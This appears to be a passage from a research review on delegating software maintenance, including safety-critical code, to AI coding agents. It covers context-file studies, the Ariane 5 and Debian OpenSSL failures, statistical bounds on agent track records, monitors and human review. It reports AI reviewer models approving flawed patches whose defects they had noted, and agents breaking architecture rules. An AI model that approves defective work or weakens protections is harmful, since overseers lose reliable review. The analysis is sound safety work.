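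The rulebook took more interpretation. A keyword search produced 1,645 candidate sentences. Claude Opus 5.5 picked out the real rules and translated each one into a list of folders and forbidden imports, and Ghimire reviewed every translation. About half of the rules were impossible to check, often because they named parts of the program that didn't correspond to a particular folder. That left 184 rules in 115 projects. An ordinary program then read the import statements in two versions of the code, the one from when someone added each rule and the latest one.

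The program flagged 51 rules as already broken by the code on the day they were written. Human reviewers confirmed 33 of them, which is 18% of all the rules. The true share is probably higher, because the program had missed a violation in 5 of 40 rules that seemed to hold. If it missed initial violations at the same rate across all 129 rules that seemed to hold, the share would be about 27%.

In 26 of the 33 confirmed cases, every offending import was older than the project's first context file. Ghimire and Damian conclude that teams often write down the architecture they want instead of the one they have. One project banned a user-interface library that its code still imported in 132 places. The team noted in the file that it was removing the library, and 74 imports remained at the last check. Another project banned a JSON package that its business code imported in 107 places, and that number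 never changed.

An agent that reads such a rule may also find code that breaks it. Suppose the pump's motor driver already imports a unit-conversion function from the interface. The rule may be out of date, it may be a goal the code doesn't yet meet, or the import may be a dangerous mistake. The agent could determine which if it knew the reason for the rule. If the rule exists so that no single fault can defeat both dose checks, the import is dangerous, because an error in the shared conversion would make both checks wrong.

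Projects kept their maps fairly current. Of 44,732 path claims that were correct at first, 2.6% went stale during a median follow-up of 1.7 months. Someone fixed 61% of the stale claims, usually in the same commit that moved the code. But the follow-up was short, and an accurate map helps an agent less than an accurate rule, because the agent can list the folders itself.

Ghimire and Damian also asked whether agents break the rules more often than people do. Of the 7,480 commits to code that a rule covered, 1,728 bore visible traces of a coding agent. Five of these (0.29%) and nine of the others (0.16%) added a violation. The agents' rate is about 1.8 times as high, but the comparison rests on only 14 violating commits. Comparing commits within each project gives an odds ratio of 2.6, where 1 would mean no difference. The 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 10.2, so the data fit anything from slightly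 fewer violations by agents to about ten times as many. Some of the other commits also came from agents but bore no obvious trace of them. Ghimire and Damian estimate that a firm answer would need about 54,000 commits.

### Instructions without reasons

Most instructions to agents come with no explanation. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) surveyed 22,854 popular, active repositories and found that 26.3% have an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in their top folder. Language models split these files into 341,852 statements and labelled them, and by their labels 74.0% of directives give no reason. Most projects explain at least one directive, but only 10.8% mention an incident or other evidence, the kind of record that distinguishes the two copies of the pump's repository.

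The 74% overstates how often a design reason is missing, because many directives concern matters such as commit message format, and an agent can follow those without knowing why. The labels are also uncertain. In a small check, the models and a human reviewer agreed about 82% of the time on whether a statement was a rule or a description, but at most half the time on its subject.

Zarzycki leaves open whether giving reasons changes what agents do. The paired-reasons test could answer this if the experimenter put the two reasons in the context files instead of in incident reports.

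### Whether context files help

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents solve more tasks when they have a context file. They ran four agent-model pairs on 300 SWE-bench tasks from projects without context files, and on 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known projects with context files written by their developers. For both sets, they also had agents write context files using the command each agent's maker recommends. The table shows the average change from having no file.

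| Who wrote the file | Tasks | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 300 from SWE-bench | −0.5% | +20% |
| Agent | 138 new | −2% | +23% |
| Developers | 138 new | +2.4% | up to +19% |

None of the changes in success is statistically significant. The developers' files did significantly better than the agents' files, though (p = 0.038).

The agents took the files into account. They used a package tool called uv 1.6 times per task on average when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. But overviews of the repository did not help them reach the relevant code sooner, which fits the view that agents have little need for overviews.

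In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran a smaller experiment on 17 tasks from three projects. The agent had no context file, had the whole file loaded throughout, or could open wiki pages when it wanted them, which is close to consulting a memory. Claude Code solved 53.3%, 55.6% and 55.6% of its attempts under the three conditions, and Codex solved 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%. These differences are too small to interpret, because Khatri estimates that the experiment would have detected even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time.

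Khatri also examined attempts that had narrowly failed and concluded that the agents lacked skill more than information. In one, the agent built the whole optimisation the task required but introduced a bug. A context file may have saved time in one project, opshin, whose file warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With that file loaded, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about a quarter sooner, although on only five tasks. Khatri also cites a study by Lulla and colleagues in which context files reduced running time and the amount of text the agents produced.

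Even if agents clearly succeeded more often with the files, that would not prove they had used what the files contained. Zarzycki cites an experiment, *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (2026), in which random rules helped as much as carefully chosen ones.

A null result is just as hard to interpret, because these studies graded patches with ordinary tests. A context file that explained the pump's two checks might stop an agent from merging them, yet leave the pass rate unchanged. Written guidance looks more useful when the grader also checks the design, as SWE-Gate did when it stated its requirements.

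The agent-written files are a simple form of memory, because an agent writes them in one session and reads them in later ones. This is already common. Zarzycki found that 41.7% of instruction sets had at least one commit marked as AI-assisted. But in the experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, the agent wrote its file after surveying the repository and before working on it. Such a file can hold little that the agent couldn't find again in a later session, which may be why it didn't help. Notes from a session in which a maintainer had corrected the agent would be a fairer test of memory, since they could contain reasons that are nowhere in the code.

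### Rebuilding libraries from documents

A stricter test of documents removes the code. Sas, Mitrović and colleagues (2026), in *The Code of Theseus*, had an agent rebuild 29 small Python libraries, most or all of them under about 8,000 lines, from descriptions alone. Language models wrote the descriptions from a list of each library's modules and dependencies and from files such as its README. In one condition, the agent received a statement of what users want from the library. In the other, it also received detailed requirements and a description of the architecture.

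Both conditions included 30% of the library's tests and a list of the modules, classes and functions that the tests use. Sas and colleagues kept the remaining tests hidden. They also compared the rebuilt library's structure with the original's, using the same F1 measure that was used for Sapunov's maps, but only on modules not in the list.

| Measure | Intent only | With requirements and architecture | Difference (95% interval) |
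|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests passed | 33.7% | 35.8% | +2.1 points (−1.6 to +5.8) |
| Module F1 | 0.54 | 0.63 | +0.09 (+0.05 to +0.15) |
| Module recall | 0.51 | 0.63 | +0.12 (+0.06 to +0.17) |
| Agreement on which classes and functions belong together (1 is perfect) | 0.92 | 0.88 | −0.04 (−0.08 to +0.02) |

The extra documents made the rebuilt libraries look more like the originals but had no clear effect on whether they worked. The agent ran out of steps in 69% of runs, so it may not have had time to turn a better design into working code.

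Part of the structural gain may come from copying. The documents name some of the original modules, and the agent created 70% of those when it had seen the documents and 58% when it had not. Sas and colleagues argue against this explanation because documents that named more modules did not produce larger gains. Either way, the result concerns how the code is organised, and a model given only modules, dependencies and README files can't recover a reason that nobody recorded there.

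Requirements such as reliability and security scored lowest. For the best of three document writers, a language-model judge gave them 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.75 for requirements about what the software does. The pump's protection against single faults is a reliability requirement. A recovered description would probably mention both the interface and the motor driver, and an agent would rebuild both, but the agent might well make the motor driver read the limit stored in the interface.

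Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, is much more optimistic about documents. He asked Claude Code to implement a 926-word specification of a coding agent. He then gave the resulting agent the same specification, and it wrote a second agent. After checking both programs by hand, he concluded that the specification is the lasting product and the code is disposable. His later *Knowledge as Code* has a different emphasis, placing the theory mainly in code.

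The specification was short, and coding agents are a familiar kind of program, so the model could fill many gaps from its training. Monperrus acknowledges that the method may not work for much longer specifications. Another problem is that regenerating an old program discards every design decision that the specification omits. He advises that a specification describe what a program does and not how. If the pump's specification required only that the pump refuse excessive rates, a regenerated version could meet it with one check. Whoever writes the specification would have to know to add that the motor must stay within the limit after any single fault.

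### Recovering design choices from code

If documents are incomplete, the next session may still recover the design from the code that the last one wrote. Lin (2026) tested this in *BUILD-AND-FIND* with pairs of agents. The builder writes a repository from a specification that the finder doesn't see. The finder then receives the repository and answers 15 multiple-choice questions about the behaviour and design choices in the specification. One question asks how a web framework arranges the components that process each request. Six models, each at two levels of effort, served as both builder and finder on two tasks, a small database and a web framework.

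The finders answered 96.7% of the questions correctly with repositories that compiled and 97.2% with no repository. The questions were so easy to guess that these scores are almost no evidence that agents can recover design choices from code, and Lin describes this as the central limitation of the tasks. In a small additional check that removed the answer options from eight questions, the finders answered correctly in 38 of 48 cases with a repository and 13 of 48 without one. This is better evidence, though it covers only two repositories.

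Because nearly all the scores were high, Lin compared how much of each repository the finders had to read. For each finder and task, he divided the amount read in one builder's repositories by the lowest amount for any builder, using only runs with every answer correct. If a finder reads 30 kilobytes of one repository and 20 of another, and 20 is the lowest amount, the ratios are 1.5 and 1. Averaged over finders and tasks, the lowest ratios in the high-effort group were 1.03 for GPT-5.5's repositories and 1.32 for GPT-5.4-mini's.

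Lin treats a low score as a sign that the design is easy to find. But a short repository can get a low score without being clear, since the measure doesn't adjust for length. A finder that has already guessed the answers may also stop reading early. The questions also cover only which choice the builder made, not why.

### One large change guided by a specification

*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) reports a case where a written specification guided an agent through more than thirty sessions. The codebase, which adds a coding agent to the editor VS Code, has 717,725 lines in 3,648 files. Much of the code relied on a panel staying open while the model was answering. If the user closed the panel, the answer was lost. Abenhaïm wanted the answer to continue in the background and reappear, with nothing missing or repeated, when the user reopened the panel.

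The agent first wrote a specification of the change. In each of 14 further sessions, it compared the specification with the source code and corrected any errors it found. It made about 85 corrections in all, and the number of files it expected to change rose from 110 to 160. When the agent found no errors in the fourteenth session, Abenhaïm froze the 55-page specification, and the agent wrote the code. The agent then compared the code with the specification in another 17 sessions and made 116 more corrections, stopping after it found no errors in two sessions in a row. The whole change touched 189 files, took three days and cost $2,430.

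No human reviewed the code. The existing tests still passed, but none of them covered the new behaviour. Abenhaïm judged the change a success because the program behaved as he had asked on its first run and he noticed no bugs in about thirty later sessions. He also wrote the codebase, ran the agent and reported the results, and his company distributes the agent. Anyone can download the program and try closing a panel, but the source code is private, so outsiders can't inspect the design.

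The agent's own audits are weak evidence that few defects remained. The fifth audit found two defects and the eighth found thirteen. The fifteenth found ten, and the next two found none. Earlier corrections may have introduced some of the later defects, but the jumps suggest that a single audit can miss many. If an audit has a 30% chance of finding a particular defect, two independent audits will both miss it 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. These audits were not fully independent, since the same model carried them all out.

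The specification was one of several things that carried knowledge between sessions. The agent's standing instructions ran to about 250,000 characters and included hundreds of rules that Abenhaïm had added after earlier failures. In his request, he warned the agent about timing problems in the existing code and explained why he wanted the change. He had the theory of the program and was there throughout, although he did not read the new code.

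One success refutes the claim that an agent could never make such a change without human code review, at least for visible behaviour. It doesn't establish a success rate, and Abenhaïm chose the task himself and had no comparison group. It also shows little about the health of the design, which was Naur's concern. The only evidence of that is a later adjustment to the interface, which required changes to one source file and its tests. Abenhaïm sees this as a possible sign of clean architecture, but one small request is a very easy test of how well a design accommodates new requirements. In a harder test, new sessions would attempt several larger features, and each feature would be tried both with and without the specification. If both groups did equally well, the specification would be giving the agent nothing useful that it couldn't get from the code and its standing instructions.

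## What this means for delegating the maintenance of safety-critical software

Abenhaïm's agent changed 189 files without human review, but the worst likely result of a mistake was a lost answer in a code editor. Software is safety-critical if its failure can injure or kill people, as with aircraft controls, car brakes and industrial plants. The makers of such software must usually justify each change to an outside assessor, so anyone who wants an agent to maintain it needs evidence that the agent's changes are safe, whether or not the agent understands them.

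### What the standards require of a change

Three standards cover much of this software: DO-178C for aircraft, IEC 61508 for industrial equipment and ISO 26262 for cars. *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (2016) quotes the IEC 61508 rule for changes that affect earlier stages of the work. Under this rule, developers must analyse the impact of a change to find out which software modules it affects and which earlier safety activities they have to repeat.

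*Software Engineers' Information Seeking Behavior in Change Impact Analysis* (Borg, Alégroth and Runeson, 2017) describes how one maker of industrial automation systems assesses the impact of code changes. Hundreds of engineers work on its system, which has more than a million lines of code. Before committing any change, a developer answers twelve questions. Some of the answers are lists, such as the modified files with their safety classifications or the tests to run, which a coding agent could probably draft from the repository. The developer must also state whether the problem is safety-critical, what caused it, and how the change affects the system's general properties. These questions are harder to answer without knowing what the parts are for.

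The answers become part of the safety case, the argument and evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) points out that a change can invalidate the evidence or the argument, and that developers traditionally check for this by hand. Merging the infusion pump's two dose checks, for example, would leave every test passing, but the pump would no longer have the protection against single faults that the safety case claims.

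According to Borg and colleagues, ISO 26262 also requires traceability, meaning links from each requirement to the design, code and tests that satisfy it. An agent could help keep these links up to date. But some of the 14 engineers they interviewed did not find the links particularly useful for impact analysis, and engineers also searched databases and asked colleagues. A link records which code satisfies a requirement, but not necessarily why the code does so in that way.

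IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 both require developers to look for common causes, which are single faults that could defeat two protections at once. DO-178C instead uses "independence" to mean verification by someone other than the developer, which it requires for much of the verification of the most critical software. It also comes closest to Naur's concern, because it requires the design description to give the rationale for design decisions that trace back to safety-related requirements.

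The US and European aviation regulators, the FAA and EASA, both accept DO-178C. Applicants following the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) must satisfy every objective for the software's assigned level and produce data demonstrating it. EASA's matching document is *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*. These rules predate coding agents, but they concern the software and its evidence, so an agent's patch has to meet the same objectives as a person's. A 2024 ISO and IEC technical report, TR 5469, covers the use of AI to develop safety functions, but technical reports inform developers without binding them.

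### A flight limit that no longer held

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up less than a minute after ignition. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software that had worked on Ariane 4.

Two identical units, one active and one on standby, measured the rocket's movements. Their software included an alignment function, which calculates the directions of gravity and north while the rocket stands on the launch pad. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. If the countdown stopped in its last seconds, this let the launch team restart it without waiting at least 45 minutes for a new alignment. The feature proved useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the developers kept it so that the two rockets would share the same software.

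The alignment function converts a number related to horizontal velocity into an integer, which causes an error if the number is too large. The developers had identified seven variables that could cause such errors and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%, reasoning that these variables were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true of horizontal velocity on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

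About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, the number exceeded the limit and the standby unit shut down. The active unit failed for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then interpreted the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and turned the engine nozzles sharply to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

The decision to leave the variable unprotected depended on Ariane 4's trajectory. Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory, but the code had not changed, so reviewers had no patch to question. The Board found no reference to the justification in the source code, and thought the volume of documentation had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. The oversight was also partly deliberate, because the project partners had jointly agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' requirements. The Board praised the project's documents for their completeness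 and traceability, but good records of the kind the standards require did not lead anyone to compare the old limit with the new trajectory.

Testing could have made up for the missing knowledge. Simulations run afterwards with the real trajectory reproduced the failure. The developers had planned to include the real units in full flight simulations, but in 1992 they decided to use software stand-ins. The Board recommended realistic tests and advised the programme to "give the justification documents the same attention as code". An agent preparing old code for a new product could usefully list every assumption of this kind. To check this assumption, it would have needed trajectory data that the specification left out.

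### Two lines that looked faulty

OpenSSL is a widely used encryption library. It generates secret keys from random numbers, and an attacker who can guess the numbers can reproduce the keys. In 2006, a maintainer for Debian, a free operating system, removed two similar lines of OpenSSL's code to stop warnings that it used memory before anything had been stored there. One line was dispensable, but the other mixed unpredictable data into the random number generator. Without that line, almost the only input that varied was the process number, which the operating system assigns to each running program and which had at most 32,768 values.

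Debian disclosed the flaw in May 2008 in an advisory, *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*, in which Weimer (2008) credits Luciano Bello with the discovery. According to Debian's *CVE-2008-0166*, the predictable numbers make it easier for remote attackers to guess keys by trying each possibility in turn. Trying 32,768 possibilities at a thousand guesses a second takes about 33 seconds.

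Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem, because each key looked random by itself. Generating several keys in a row on one machine would not have helped either, since each run of the program gets a different process number. Comparing keys from many machines could have revealed it. If all 32,768 values are equally likely, then among keys of the same type from 214 machines, there is an even chance that two are identical. But a tester would have to suspect the generator before thinking of that test.

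The maintainer had first asked on a mailing list for OpenSSL's developers, admitting that he didn't know how the removal would affect the generator. One reply favoured removing the lines if that helped with debugging. Naur wanted newcomers to work closely with people who have the theory, and a brief email exchange was a poor substitute for that.

People made the mistakes in both cases, so neither is evidence that agents are worse. But an agent that cleans up warnings will regularly encounter code like OpenSSL's. If Debian's change would have passed a test suite, passing that suite isn't enough to justify letting an agent make such changes alone.

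### How many safe changes would be enough

A company might set aside the question of understanding and rely on the agent's record. Suppose that every change has the same unknown probability *p* of being unsafe, and that the changes are independent. The probability that *n* changes are all safe is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a perfect record would have only a 5% chance:

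(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 2.996. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one change in 10,000 is unsafe therefore takes about 30,000 changes with no unsafe ones. If one is unsafe, the number required rises to about 47,400.

A limit of one unsafe change in 10,000 is not extreme, since a program that goes through 1,000 changes at that rate still has a 9.5% chance of receiving at least one unsafe change. Yet a team that makes 20 changes per working day would need 1,500 working days, or about six years, to complete the 30,000 changes needed to test an agent against that limit. The agent's maker would probably replace the underlying model several times in that period, and an old model's record may not apply to a new one. Even an agent with a true rate of one in 30,000, three times better than required, would have only a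 37% chance of completing the test without an unsafe change.

The 30,000 changes also have to be independent and of the same kind as the work the company wants to delegate. If an agent runs 100 times on each of 300 tasks and the result depends only on the task, the 30,000 results are worth no more than 300 trials, and the upper bound is 1%. A record of changes to web forms is also weak evidence about changes to motor control software. In a real project, changes also build on each other, as when SWE-Maintain's agents inherited failures from their own earlier code.

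The record's reliability depends on how well the checks recognise unsafe changes. If they detect only a share *d* of them, a perfect record puts a bound on *d* × *p*, so the bound on *p* rises to 3/(*dn*). With *d* = 0.5, the company needs a perfect record over 60,000 changes. Ordinary tests detect almost no mistakes like Debian's, so no number of passes would be enough for those.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, found the same obstacle in running software to measure how often it fails. Life-critical systems may need a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, or one failure in about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers would wait more than a million years on average to see one failure in a single copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

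Repairing each fault and extrapolating from the improvement did not solve the problem. For six example programs, Butler and Finelli calculated that finding the last fault alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood also concludes, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that scientific grounds support only fairly modest claims of reliability. IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also acknowledges the difficulty of demonstrating extremely high reliability this way.

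Human engineers don't have a record of 30,000 safe changes either. Employers trust them partly because they can explain a change, answer objections and recognise when a question is beyond them, and partly because other people check their work. The 3/*n* bound therefore doesn't show that agents are less safe than people, but it does mean that a company still has to ask whether an agent understands the code, even after a few hundred successful patches.

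### Why a compiler needs no theory

Engineers trust compilers with the software that flies aircraft, even though a compiler has no theory of the programs it translates. It is fair to ask why a coding agent should need a theory of the code it maintains.

The comparison with a compiler correctly suggests that understanding isn't the only basis for trust. But a compiler has a much easier job in one respect, because the language definition determines what the compiled program may do. The compiler never has to decide what the programmer should have asked for, while someone handling a maintenance request often does. Thousands of projects also use the same version of a compiler, and it normally gives the same output for the same input. Its users therefore build up a large record on one kind of work and can reproduce the errors they find.

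Under DO-178C, aircraft makers test the compiled program, so they also check what the compiler did rather than relying on its reputation alone. To use a tool without verifying its output, they generally have to qualify it, which includes showing that it meets its stated requirements. Such requirements would be hard to write for an agent whose work includes interpreting vague requests.

An agent's work resembles a compiler's when the old program defines the correct result, as in renaming variables or translating code into another language. But someone still has to decide what counts as the same behaviour. Merging the pump's checks does not change its behaviour until a fault occurs, so comparing the two versions only in fault-free operation would not reveal the difference.

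### What a proof leaves open

A machine-checked proof can give some of an agent's patches a stronger guarantee than a compiler's reputation provides. People state a property the program must have, the agent writes the code and the proof, and a small program checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the agent or follow its reasoning. The proof also covers every case in the stated property, so it doesn't depend on thousands of trials.

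For Ariane 5, let *v* be the horizontal velocity, *b*(*v*) the number that the software converts, and *L* the largest number it can convert. The developers could have set out to prove that

*b*(*v*) ≤ *L* for every *v* from 0 to *V*

where *V* is the highest velocity the rocket reaches while the alignment function is running. The statement is true for Ariane 4's *V* and false for Ariane 5's. A proof checker can't tell which value of *V* describes the rocket on the launch pad. But the proof would have forced someone to write *V* down as a condition, where the Ariane 5 team could hardly have missed it.

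The required property can also be wrong. The specification of the measuring units required the processor to stop after any such error. The software complied, so a proof of compliance would have confirmed the behaviour that destroyed the rocket. The Board attributed this rule to the Ariane programme's habit of considering only random hardware failures, for which switching to a backup is sensible.

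Someone with the theory therefore has to check the specification. If the agent that writes the code also writes the specification, one misunderstanding can affect both, and the proof will still succeed. An agent could make the human check easier by deleting each protection in turn and listing the deletions after which the proof still succeeds. Engineers who know why each protection exists could then decide which of these deletions the specification should forbid. This would not find protections that the program needs but has never had.

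### Monitors, second opinions and narrow tasks

A monitor is a separate component that watches the program and puts the system into a safe state if the program breaks a simple rule. It can limit the harm from a bad patch that nobody has understood, but only if a safe state exists. An industrial machine can often stop, but the Ariane units could not restart in flight because recalculating the rocket's orientation after a shutdown was too difficult. Their error handling was a kind of monitor that detected a real error but wrongly responded by shutting the units down.

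The standby unit did not help, because it ran the same software as the active one. Running different versions of a program and letting them vote helps, but people easily overestimate how much. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail once in a million runs, with one run per second. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two versions fail together within an hour is about 10⁻⁸. Without that assumption, the probability of system failure could be as high as about 1%.

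Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People tend to find the same cases difficult, and two language models trained on similar text may also fail on the same ones.

A second model is therefore a doubtful substitute for an independent reviewer. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on plausible but wrong patches. At a high effort setting, the model Haiku accepted 28 wrong patches, and in 16 of those reviews it had described the defect. It may have decided that the original request did not require the missing behaviour. Judging whether a program needs behaviour that the request doesn't mention calls for a theory of the codebase. Another 106 reviews in the study raised no concern.

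A company can also restrict an agent to code that has no safety function. The restriction has to come from something the agent can't edit, such as file permissions, and someone has to put the boundary in the right place. On Ariane 5, the alignment function had no purpose after lift-off, so a project could easily have classified it as harmless. But it ran on the same processor as the measurements that guided the rocket, and when it failed, those measurements stopped too. Drawing the boundary therefore requires the same impact analysis that the restriction was supposed to let the agent skip.

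### What reviewers still understand

All these safeguards depend on people who can recognise a bad specification or a misplaced boundary. If those people stop writing code, they may lose some of the knowledge they need.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, which supported the research, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

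The largest gap was in debugging questions, which is worrying if these developers are expected to catch an agent's mistakes. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the group without AI learned by encountering and fixing more errors. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Four participants who handed over all the coding averaged 39%, while seven who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the more capable ones may have asked better questions.

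In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) studied a task closer to reviewing a change than learning a library is. They asked 35 people to find errors planted in code. Each participant worked on one program they had written alone, one they had written with a language model, and one they had never seen.

| | Written alone | Written with a model | Never seen |
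|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Share of marked errors that were not errors | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The loss from working with a model was fairly small, and the model cut the average programming time from 24 minutes 41 seconds to 14 minutes 31 seconds. Searching for errors took only 30 seconds longer on average, far less than the ten minutes saved, but the time saved did not make up for the errors that people missed. The programs were single methods, and participants searched them soon after writing them. Several participants expected the difference to grow with larger tasks.

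The last column matters most for autonomous agents, because the reviewer of an agent's patch is reading code they have never seen. Reviewers have always read unfamiliar code, but the author used to know it. Suppose an author and a reviewer miss errors independently, at the rates in the table. If the author wrote the code alone, the two would together miss 0.115 × 0.331, or about 4% of the errors. If the author worked with a model, they would miss about 7%. If an agent wrote the code and only the reviewer checked it, 33% would remain. The first two figures are probably too low, since some errors are hard for everyone, but losing a knowledgeable author could matter more than the drop from 88.5% to 80% in the share of errors an author finds after working with a model.

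Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, measured the effect of an agent more directly. They had 54 computer science students build a small web game, either with an agent that edited the code or with a chatbot that gave only short, general snippets. The students then answered questions about their own code. The agent group scored 0.63 on questions about the purpose of a piece of code, and the chatbot group scored 0.86. The groups scored almost the same, 0.74 and 0.75, on questions about what would happen if the code changed.

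This resembles the difference between knowing what code does and knowing why it is there, although "purpose" here meant something simple, such as keeping the displayed board up to date. Students who accepted the agent's edits file by file understood more than those who accepted them automatically (0.78 against 0.62), but they also had stronger backgrounds and still scored below the chatbot group's average.

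When the students later had to extend their games without the agent, the two groups did about equally well. The agent group started from better code but understood it less, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. A company could likewise see no drop in performance for a long time, until a change required understanding the code. Oertel and colleagues also mention a study of 21 developers that found no major difference in comprehension with or without AI, so the loss of understanding isn't inevitable.

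These experiments lasted a few hours at most, used older models, and did not involve safety engineers. Developers' reports suggest that the problem also exists outside the laboratory. Developers interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described accepting working code before anyone could explain it. Some then asked agents to diagnose the faults in that code and relied on regression tests to check the repairs. Under that arrangement, nobody could answer the impact-analysis questions about causes and safety.

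Reviewers may also look for the wrong things. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), participants who trusted AI more expected fewer logical errors in code labelled as AI-written and paid more attention to its quality and consistency. A change like the one in Debian would look good by that standard, since it makes the code shorter and removes a warning.

### Matching the evidence to the task

A company can decide separately for each kind of maintenance task whether to delegate it, because tasks differ in how much they depend on unwritten reasons. For most tasks, passing the tests is too weak a criterion. In SWE-Shield, at least 28% of one agent's passing patches broke a design constraint. The table lists stronger proposed evidence for each kind of task. This evidence goes beyond what the standards spell out, and their requirements would still apply.

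| Maintenance task | Understanding it needs | Evidence that would justify delegating it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a comment or a user guide | What the code does, and which comments record reasons | The compiled program is identical, and a person has approved any change to a recorded reason |
| Rename, reformat or translate code | What counts as the same behaviour, including timing and behaviour after a fault | A machine-checked proof of equivalence that covers the relevant faults |
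| Fix a bug in code with no safety function | How the code is structured and what it shares with safety functions | Hidden tests, enforced separation from safety functions, and a long record on the same kind of bug |
| Remove a warning or apparent duplication | Why the code is written that way | Approval by someone who knows the reason, and tests of the property that the code protects |
| Add a feature that affects a protection | The reasons for the protection and the faults it guards against | Good results on paired-reason tests, tests with deliberate faults, and human approval of the design before the agent writes code |
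| Reuse a component in a new product | The conditions under which each old decision holds | A person's comparison of every listed assumption with the new conditions, and full simulations with real equipment and data |
| Change a specification, a monitor or the limits on the agent | How the whole system relates to the world, and which harms matter | None available today would justify full delegation; an agent can draft the change, but people who have the theory should decide |
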